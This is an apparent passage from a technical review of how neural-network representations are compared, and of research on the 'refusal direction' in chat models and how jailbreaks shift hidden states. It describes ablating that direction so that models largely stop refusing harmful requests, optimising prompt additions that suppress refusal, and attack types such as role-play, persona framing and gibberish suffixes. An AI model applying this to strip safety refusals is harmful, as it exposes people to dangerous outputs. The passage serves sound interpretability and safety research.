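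| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

The row on misleading sentence pairs is the most relevant to safety because a jailbreak, like these pairs, is an unusual input on which otherwise similar models may behave differently. The models in that row differed only in their fine-tuning seed and did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures predicted some of this variation from hidden states on ordinary data alone, and CKA predicted the least. None of them did well on the antonym and numerical tests.

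### Redrawing the CKA map

False alarms are just as easy to produce in a real network. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove what happens when a researcher copies a set of states and moves some of them further and further in one direction. If only one of n states moves, CKA between the copy and the original tends to

1/(n − 1) × (squared length of that state / average squared length) × √D

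Each length is a state's distance from the mean before the move. D, an effective number of dimensions, is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the components' squared variances. For a state of average length among 10,000, with D = 100, the CKA limit is about 0.001. The other 9,999 states have not moved, but the distant one now dominates the copy's table of dot products. The shift need not affect the next layer, because that layer's weights can be at right angles to it.

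Davari and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 and took its last hidden states for 10,000 images. They then moved the states for one class at a time, in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA between the original and moved states fell to near zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the state for a single image also lowered CKA, but it had to move very far.

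Davari and colleagues then manipulated the network itself. A CKA map is a grid with the score for every pair of layers, and researchers use such maps to draw conclusions about how networks are organised. Davari and colleagues continued training the network to match a map they had chosen while keeping its original outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they pushed the scores between all layers up, and 85.4% after they pushed them down. They also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a sword, and a bow and arrow, all with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with uniformly high scores, some images from one class had moved far away from everything else in the last hidden layer, although the training goals did not specify outliers.

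Ordinary training doesn't optimise for a chosen CKA map, so these maps show that such results are possible, but not that they are common. Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA or on work that uses it, and that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications. They are more worried about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded models.

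However, outliers do distort real CKA maps. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that very wide or deep networks have a large block of late layers with very similar states. Davari and colleagues recount that later work traced the block to a few dominant images.

Optimising CKA can also fail to make models work differently, even when that is the researcher's aim. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models were trained to have lower CKA with each other. The scores fell, but the models' next-word predictions barely changed. Their gradients, which give the direction in which further training would push the hidden states, also stayed very similar. The same method did change the gradients in image classifiers.

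### Why one function allows many geometries

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out exactly how freely a network can rearrange its hidden states without changing what it does, for a network simple enough to solve. The network has two layers of weights and linear units. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden state W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x. They derive a formula for all pairs of W₁ and W₂ that achieve the lowest possible error on a task.

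Most of these solutions place almost no restriction on the hidden states. For a network that had to link items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task. The table of dot products between inputs, which is the starting point for CKA, can therefore take almost any form. But in solutions where the hidden states and the second layer's weights are together as small as possible, the training data determine the table completely, and the hidden states can only be rotated.

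Braun and colleagues then asked what might favour solutions with a fixed table. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise does, because the error in both cases depends only on the product W₂W₁. Input noise, for example, adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². An invertible change to the hidden states does not change this product if the second layer's weights undo it.

Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. Take a single hidden unit with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂, where w₁w₂ = 1 and the input has a typical size of 1. An error in w₂ gets multiplied by the hidden value, w₁, and an error in w₁ gets multiplied by w₂. If the noise in each weight has a small variance s², the expected squared error grows by about

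s² × (w₁² + w₂²)

With both weights at 1, this is 2s². If we multiply the hidden value by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, as in the false alarm at the start, it rises to 100.01s². The output is the same, but the network is now fifty times as sensitive to noise in its weights. A network that has to tolerate such noise therefore cannot stretch its features freely. In the full model, this sensitivity is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant, where X contains all the inputs, and the solutions that minimise it are exactly the small ones with a fixed table.

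Two networks that solve the same task and are both as robust as possible to weight noise must have the same table, which restores a link between function and geometry. Braun and colleagues tested RSA and linear regression, not CKA, but identical tables give a CKA of 1 by definition.

Real networks probably tend in this direction, since common training methods favour small weights. Braun and colleagues call this a bias rather than a general principle. They also trained a non-linear network on handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden states into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predictions on the training set. When they expanded such networks while keeping the output exactly the same, for example by adding units with no outgoing weight, most of the expanded versions got worse faster as noise was added to the weights. A false alarm is therefore less likely when two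 models come from the same ordinary training process than when their histories differ or are unknown, which fits the warning from Davari and colleagues.

A CKA of 1 at one layer is compatible with any change to the weights in later layers, and those changes can entirely alter the model's function.

### Reorganising the units behind the same score

CKA also doesn't depend on which unit does what, since rotating the hidden states leaves the score unchanged. To see what this can hide, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained some normally and others with an extra clustering loss, which pushed units that preferred the same digit to respond similarly. They used 20 random seeds for each condition and compared the 800 units just before the output.

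CKA averaged 0.976 both between pairs of ordinary networks and between ordinary and clustered networks. RSA and a score based on Procrustes did not differ significantly between the two comparisons either. Bertram and colleagues also used Gromov-Wasserstein similarity, which treats each unit as a point, placed according to how the unit responds to the images. It uses the matching between two networks' points that best preserves the distances within each network, and is 1 if the two sets of points have the same shape. This similarity was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.502 between ordinary and clustered ones.

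The clustered networks also worked differently in some respects. Bertram and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer for each digit. In the clustered networks, the contributions were concentrated in fewer units, and different digits shared fewer of them. A measure of this overlap was 0.407, compared with 0.463 for the ordinary networks. Units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other in the clustered networks. On heavily blurred images, the clustered networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary networks 31.8%.

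Only the blur result among these concerns behaviour on unusual inputs, and it is weak. The difference is significant when averaged over the heavy blur levels but not at any single level. The two groups also differed slightly on clean images, with accuracies of 98.6% and 98.3%. They behave alike for most purposes, and the high CKA correctly reflects this. There is much stronger evidence that they reach their answers through different units.

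Bertram and colleagues caution that they tested only one clustering loss on a shallow network. Besides clustering the units, the loss changed how sharply they respond and how they connect, so the experiment can't attribute the differences in behaviour to clustering alone. They also say they have not validated Gromov-Wasserstein similarity against known circuit differences between systems, and they do not claim that it identifies causal circuits. They see the results as showing which conclusions CKA can support, not as invalidating it.

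### Scores inflated by too few inputs

CKA gives high scores to unrelated states when there are few inputs and many coordinates. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has a large dot product with itself and relatively small ones with other random vectors. Each set of states therefore produces a table of dot products with large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, so two tables look alike even when the states are unrelated. Researchers can correct the scores for this effect.

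Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the size of the effect. For n inputs and two sets of random states with p and q coordinates, it comes to

CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (n + 1)/p) × (1 + (n + 1)/q))

For two models with 4,096 coordinates each, this approximation gives 0.98 with 100 prompts, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.29 with 10,000. Real hidden states are not random and vary mostly along a small number of directions, so the inflation should be smaller in practice, but it can still matter. Bertram and colleagues used the uncorrected formula with 500 images and 800 units, for which the approximation gives 0.61. Their two conditions had the same dimensions, so the comparison between them is fair, but 0.976 is closer to chance than it looks.

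The correction removes the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. Corrected scores run from −1 to 1 and average about zero for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The uncorrected score rose towards 1 as the number of columns increased, while the corrected score stayed at zero.

They found the same problem in brain scans of people who had looked at 720 images. Shuffling which scan went with which image barely lowered the uncorrected CKA between the scans and an image network. Corrected CKA was zero for shuffled scans and slightly positive for correctly matched ones. Only the corrected scores reproduced the established finding that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas its later ones. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, the corrected score was about zero even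 when the recordings were correctly matched to the images.

A corrected score can still be unstable if the sample is small. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilised at about 10,000 images. More inputs and a better formula would not change the scores for the edits at the start, because 0.71 and 0.99995 are already the values CKA has with unlimited prompts.

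### Where CKA works well

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA because other similarity measures often failed to match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten image networks with the same design from different random seeds. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the measures based on CCA.

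Plain CCA does badly because it gives every direction equal weight, including the many small ones that mostly contain noise from the random seed. This counts in CKA's favour, although CCA is unaffected by stretching and so would give a perfect score in the false alarm with two features. Ding and colleagues found that even PWCCA, which weights directions unequally, put the seventh layers of two BERT models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. They favour Procrustes as a compromise between ignoring small directions, which misses some real changes, and counting them fully, which picks up noise. CKA's lead may be smaller for language models, since all the measures did reasonably well when Kornblith and colleagues repeated their check on transformers.

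CKA has also tracked behaviour in some tests. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment that deleted neurons from image networks. CKA and Procrustes followed the resulting change in behaviour more closely than CCA measures did. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reports tests that replaced a trained layer's weights either with their values from before training or with new random ones. CKA could distinguish the two cases, but it predicted the network's accuracy less well than measures that compare outputs directly.

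One of the original experiments shows a good way to use the score. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, and its accuracy dropped. CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that these layers added nothing. They then trained a classifier on each layer's states and found that accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point of the network.

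## The refusal direction: a geometric finding tested by intervention

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to guess which layers were idle, then checked the guess with classifiers. Researchers who study refusal have gone further by finding a geometric pattern in the hidden states of chat models and then editing those states to test whether refusal depended on it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) established this approach in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight (publicly downloadable) chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

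### From two averages to a cause

The geometric part is a subtraction. Record the hidden states for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, at the same layer and token position, and compute

r = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests)

So far, the refusal direction r only describes how two sets of prompts differ. It is defined as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, so the harmful average must lie further along r on the prompts used to compute it. Splitting prompts into two groups at random would also give some r. If the harmful prompts are shorter than the harmless ones or cover different topics, r will partly reflect those differences.

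Arditi and colleagues then added the direction to the hidden states while the models processed harmless requests, and the models refused. In a separate test, they removed the part of each hidden state that lies along the direction, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

The first test is about sufficiency. Adding more of this one component to the state produced by a harmless request is enough to cause a refusal. However, the added amount may be larger than any real request produces, so refusals may not normally start this way. The second test is about necessity. Without the component, the models rarely refused the kinds of requests tested, but other components may also be necessary.

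A state's cosine with the refusal direction r doesn't show that adding r causes refusals or that removing it prevents them. Suppose states for harmful requests have an average cosine of 0.6 with r, and states for harmless requests average 0.1. We would see the same numbers if r represented the topic of the request and no later layer used it. In that case, adding or removing r would not change whether the model refuses.

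The cosine with the refusal direction, r, is easier to defend once interventions on that direction have worked. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts the direction in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, checks that adding and removing it has the expected effects, and measures the cosine between the direction and the states for different questions. However, the interventions change the state's component along r, while the cosine also depends on the rest of the state. If the rest gets longer and the component along r stays the same, the cosine falls.

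Arditi and colleagues also checked whether removing the direction damaged the models in general, the fifth question for any similarity result. Scores barely changed on most ability tests but fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured the drop again and found that the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 61.1 to 52.8. They then used optimisation to find a different direction that passed both refusal tests while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Removing that direction lowered the score only to 56.7, and across seven models the loss was 40% smaller on average. Some of the original damage therefore probably came from things besides refusal that the difference of averages had picked up.

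Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say the direction's meaning is unclear. It could represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) later separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction.

### Mediation and activation patching

"Mediated" has a technical meaning in causal inference. Mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the cause is the harmfulness of the request, the intermediate variable is the component along r, and the outcome is refusal.

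Activation patching makes it possible to measure the two parts inside a network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one hidden state.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the corresponding state with the saved one.
3. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the state carries information about the landmark that later layers use.

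One can also patch a single direction by changing only the second state's component along that direction to match the saved state's.

Suppose the component along r is 8 for a harmful request and 2 for a matching harmless one, and the model refuses the harmful request 90% of the time and the harmless one 10% of the time. Patching the 8 into the harmless run raises refusals from 10% to 70%. This 60-point increase is the indirect effect, which passes through the component. Patching the 2 into the harmful run lowers refusals from 90% to 20%, still 10 points above the rate for the harmless request. Those 10 points are the direct effect, which bypasses the component. The two effects add up to 70 of the 80 points between the original refusal rates. The other 10 appear only when the component and the rest of the state change together.

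The tests by Arditi and colleagues are similar to this procedure but not identical. Removing the direction sets the component to 0, whereas a harmless request would have produced 2. Patching in the value from a matched harmless request would test mediation more cleanly and keep the component at a level that actually occurs in the model.

### Many directions, some of them at right angles

Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether the refusal direction was the only one. They looked for concept cones in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A concept cone is the set of all vectors made by adding non-negative amounts of a few perpendicular basis vectors. Every direction in the cone is supposed to pass both refusal tests.

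They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. The results got worse as they added dimensions, faster in small models than in large ones, so a five-dimensional cone contains some fairly weak directions. But even a good two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions that control refusal, including pairs at right angles (a cosine of 0). A new direction at right angles to the known one may therefore still be involved in refusal.

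Nor does a cosine of 0 mean that two directions work separately. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of averages. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. To rule out such influence, they defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions a and b satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

cos(state, a) = cos(state with b removed throughout, a)

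and the same holds with a and b exchanged.

Even when two directions a and b are at right angles, removing a can change a later state's cosine with b. Let the first coordinate of a hidden state be its component along a, the second its component along b, and the third everything else. Suppose a harmful request produces (3, 1, 12), and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, which gives (3, 4, 12). This state has length 13, so its cosine with b is 4/13, or 0.31. Removing a before that layer leaves (0, 1, 12). The layer then adds 0 to the second coordinate, and the cosine with b is only 0.08.

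The definition is flawed because it relies on cosine, which can change even when the component along a does not. If we remove b instead, the component along a stays at 3, but the state's cosine with a rises from 0.23 to 0.24 because the state is shorter. The error is small here but would be larger if b made up much of the state.

Wollschläger and colleagues then found several directions that were nearly independent of each other and of the difference of averages. Removing any one of them suppressed refusal more than removing a random direction did, though each new direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of averages. Removing several differences of averages taken from different layers brought no such gain. These interventions, rather than the angles between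 directions, are decent evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal process. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Learning where a variable is stored

Optimisation is also the basis of distributed alignment search (DAS), the main method for locating a variable that researchers think a network computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe how it works:

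1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task, with a named variable such as "the subject is plural".
2. Transform the hidden state into new coordinates with a trainable map, usually a rotation, and reserve a few of the coordinates for the variable.
3. Run the model on two inputs, copy the reserved coordinates from one run into the other, and transform back.
4. Use the algorithm to work out what the answer should now be, and train the map until the model gives that answer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
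5. Repeat the copying on new pairs of inputs. The share of answers that agree with the algorithm is the interchange accuracy.

High accuracy means that the researcher can control the model as if it contained the variable. The model may not use those coordinates when nobody intervenes, and much of the criticism of DAS is about this possibility.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Makelov and colleagues built a network of three hidden units to show how the gap can arise. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

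A run with x = 1 has the state (1, 0, 1). We patch it from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The patched state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output we would get by changing the input to 5, although the third unit still holds its old value. The patch uses the difference between the two runs in the first unit, which does not affect the output, to change the second unit, which is normally 0.

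Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed something to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first. In one set of internal units that earlier research had judged unimportant for the task, patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching all of those units slightly strengthened the preference. When they patched only the part of the direction that can affect the units' output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

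DAS's result held up much better in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The direction it found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, more than enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same trimming. This is reassuring for work on refusal, which mostly edits the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the trimming test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees genuinely carries the signal. Patching only the trimmed part of its direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so this unit would fail the test too. If the trimmed direction is scaled back to length 1, the output is 5 again, but the same is true of the supposedly illusory direction. The test can't separate the two with or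 without rescaling, so the objection stands, at least for the toy network.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The patch that reduced GPT-2's preference by 46.7% changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so a single part responsible for half the shift matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. This seems right, though it is still odd that a fraction of the units' activity has an effect that the whole does not. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing, because that experiment trained each direction on one pair of facts and never tested it on others.

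Grant and colleagues raise the worry more generally, because interventions often create hidden states that no input would produce. Suppose the normal states for some class fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They measured such departures for three common methods, including DAS and patching along a difference of averages. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore the directions in which the state has moved, but others activate pathways that are inactive in normal use. Grant and colleagues propose training the map with a penalty that keeps edited states close to normal ones.

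However, closeness is a poor guide, because an edited state can resemble normal ones and still produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, designed to stay inactive on every normal prompt in the test. They ran 1.4 million interventions, then switched the pathways off to see which successes disappeared. The edited state's distance from its nearest normal neighbours never scored above 0.62 at identifying these false successes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, it scored below chance in every model.

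Their own test confines downstream units to the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision remains. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successes as suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% on a grammar task, for a version of DAS that was barred from using the most obvious directions.

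Liu and Chen also found that optimised interventions end up using hidden pathways when there are any. This matters for the refusal results, although nobody planted pathways in those models. A difference of averages is unlikely to use one, because nobody adjusts it step by step to change the model's answer. The cones and independent directions were found by that kind of adjustment. Wollschläger and colleagues checked that text alone could affect one of their directions by optimising additions to harmful prompts to weaken it. The model then complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed the direction directly. But they also optimised the additions to produce compliance, so weakening the direction may not have caused it.

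One precaution is to choose subspaces by a criterion other than the effect of patching them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) first looks for subspaces that are as statistically independent of each other as possible, then patches them in the residual stream.

### Mappings that fit any network

DAS normally uses a rotation or another linear map, on the assumption that networks store variables along straight directions. A linear map will miss a variable stored in a more complicated way. A more flexible map could find it, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no restriction on the map, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it.

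The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that every output is reachable from every layer. Roughly, if the hidden state identifies the input, a flexible enough map can extract whatever the algorithm would have computed from that input, even if the network never computed it.

The theorem only shows that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Their experiments are more troubling because they scored the maps on new data. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John, which those models could not perform at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. A successful intervention therefore means little unless there is a limit on how flexible the map can be.

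Linear maps are safer, but they don't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable the researcher was looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The theorem doesn't apply to the refusal direction because researchers add or remove a fixed vector instead of training a map. That vector can still combine several features that happen to differ between the two sets of prompts.

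### What later models and other refusals reveal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. This suggests that different kinds of refusal have different mechanisms.

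Adding the directions suggested the opposite. Every direction Joad and colleagues added made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in nearly the same proportion across directions. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal, which ranged from moral objections to terse expressions of confusion. At the strengths in their main comparison, most directions made the models refuse almost everything, which would hide moderate differences between directions, but they report a similar pattern at lower strengths.

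Removing the directions gave a third result, which depended on the prompts used to compute them. On a mixed set of requests that the models normally refused, removing a direction computed from general safety prompts reversed 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. A plausible explanation is that each narrow direction mixes a shared refusal component with the subject matter of its own prompts, and averaging over many categories dilutes the subject matter. If so, the low cosines partly reflected the choice of prompts. Joad and colleagues say they use these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not to establish causal mediation.

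*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses matched sets of prompts to control for subject matter, and finds that refusals on safety grounds and refusals for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction. Findings from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that many more principal components are needed to explain 80% of the variance in hidden states for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for justified refusals. It suggests that removing one or a few directions may miss what matters. That is possible, but variance is weak evidence for it. In Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, a feature with a twentieth of the variance completely controlled its answer, and the extra components here could reflect more varied prompts.

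The clearest exception so far is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removed the model's refusals on a varied set of new requests, so it treats its other measurements of what those refusals depend on as correlational. One can still subtract the two averages in GPT-OSS-20B and compute any prompt's cosine with the result, but that cosine would lack the causal support that Arditi and colleagues' tests gave the direction in their 13 models.

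## Jailbreak prompts and their distance from refusal

The common explanation is that a jailbreak moves the hidden state of a harmful request away from refusal or closer to the states for harmless prompts. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a current version of this account, based on seven kinds of attack and five models. The researchers train a probe to tell safe prompts from harmful ones, and conclude that a jailbreak has deceived the model if the probe labels the prompt safe. But they fitted the probe's boundary themselves, and the model's later layers may not use it.

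An early form of the explanation placed the failure in the middle layers. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the hidden state at a prompt's last token. After a few layers, the classifiers could tell harmful prompts from normal ones with over 95% accuracy, even in models without safety training. They could also sort normal prompts, plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks into three groups almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks do not stop the early layers from detecting harm. That doesn't follow, because the classifiers could have recognised the jailbreaks by their format. The jailbreaks came from three attack methods that leave obvious traces, such as a string of gibberish or a long fictional scenario. A better test would train a classifier only on normal and plain harmful prompts, then check whether it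 labels jailbreaks as harmful.

Zhou and colleagues also converted middle-layer states into the words they made most likely. In safety-trained models, plain harmful requests gave words like "sorry", while jailbreaks gave mixed or agreeable words. To test whether these states affected compliance, they replaced the last token's state at layer 23 with one from a harmless prompt. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna 7B, but only from 0% to 2% in Llama 2 7B. Because the swap replaced the whole state, the result does not show which property of the state raised compliance or whether jailbreaks change the same property.

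### What jailbreak vectors have in common

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared types of jailbreak more directly in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, first released in 2024. The types included role-play, instructions about style, and gibberish suffixes. For each type, they took 282 harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, recorded the model's internal state in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction, and averaged the differences. This average is the jailbreak vector, the typical shift that the type of jailbreak produces. In four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for successful types was between 0.49 and 0.66.

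Ball and colleagues call this similarity moderate to high, but vectors for unrelated attacks could score about as much. Let a and b be the average states for two types of jailbreak and c the average state for the plain requests. Suppose that all three have length 1, measured from the centre of the model's states, and are at right angles, so that they have nothing in common. Then

cos(a − c, b − c) = (a·b − a·c − b·c + c·c) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

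The vectors look alike because both subtract c. Ball and colleagues included two controls, a vector for happiness and one for translating the request into Italian, which failed as a jailbreak. Both had much lower cosine similarities with the jailbreak vectors. However, the happiness vector does not subtract c, and translation may barely change the model's state. A failed jailbreak as long and elaborate as the successful ones would be a fairer comparison.

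Their intervention is better evidence. They took jailbreaks that had succeeded, subtracted a jailbreak vector from the model's state at every token, and checked whether it still gave a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of these jailbreaks that still succeeded, averaged over vectors and types of jailbreak.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
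|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |

A vector from one type of jailbreak stops most jailbreaks of other types. In three models, even the vector for gibberish suffixes stopped every other attack it was tried on, including role-play. Adding the vectors to plain requests had the opposite effect, breaking refusal more often than adding a random vector did. The edits also reduced performance, most of all in Qwen, where accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by up to 16 percentage points.

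Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks share a mechanism, but a vector taken from one jailbreak could also reverse another that works differently. Suppose a toy model adds two numbers in its hidden state and refuses if the total is above 5. A plain harmful request produces (4, 4). Attack A lowers the first number and produces (0, 4), while attack B lowers the second and produces (4, 0), so the model complies with both. A's vector is the change it causes, (−4, 0). Subtracting that vector from B's state gives (8, 0), and the model refuses again, although B changed only the second number and the two attacks' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.

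The same thing can happen in a real model. Subtracting a − c adds c, the average state for requests that the model refuses, so it should help against any jailbreak whose state has lost whatever triggers refusal, however it was lost. The transfer does show that successful jailbreaks leave the model in a state that one kind of edit can reverse.

To find out what the vectors share, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording, then removed this component from each jailbreak vector. The cosines between the vectors fell only slightly, but most of the resulting vectors were much worse at restoring refusal, as the table shows. The component that mattered most for behaviour therefore contributed little to the similarity. In MPT 7B, however, removing the component made hardly any difference.

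Successful jailbreaks also had lower cosine similarity to the harmfulness vector than plain requests did, as the common explanation predicts. But the size of the drop did not correspond to how often each type of attack worked. Two of the largest drops came from asking for a poem and from hiding the request among unrelated tasks. The poem attack succeeded 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for one role-play attack.

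### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The mismatch may arise partly because a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, which comes after the instruction and just before the answer. Hidden states at the instruction token grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the template token grouped by whether the model refused. At the template token, harmful requests that the model accepted were close to accepted harmless ones. Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong.

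Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusal alone cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may elicit words associated with refusing. This weakens the evidence from the refusal direction, since a direction that promotes such words would produce "No" whether or not the model's assessment of the request had changed. The switch to "Certainly" is still good evidence that the harmfulness direction has a different effect from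 the refusal direction.

The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the cosine between them peaks near layer 12 and falls in layers 20 to 28. Suppose an attack moves the state 4 units backwards along the refusal direction. Its component along the harmfulness direction then falls by 4 times the cosine, which is 3.6 if the cosine is 0.9 but only 0.4 if the cosine is 0.1. A researcher who measures one direction therefore cannot tell which property the attack changed when the cosine is high, and the two directions can support opposite explanations of the same jailbreak when it is low.

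Chua and colleagues found such disagreements at layer 27:

| Type of attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | active | suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | suppressed | active |
| Hiding the request in code | suppressed | suppressed |

The rewriting attack counts against the idea that jailbreaks work by moving away from refusal, because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. Persona framing similarly counts against the idea that jailbreaks make a request look harmless. While the model was writing its answer, the harmfulness signal was strong for both attacks and moderate for the code attack, so the signal can return after the prompt has failed to trigger a refusal.

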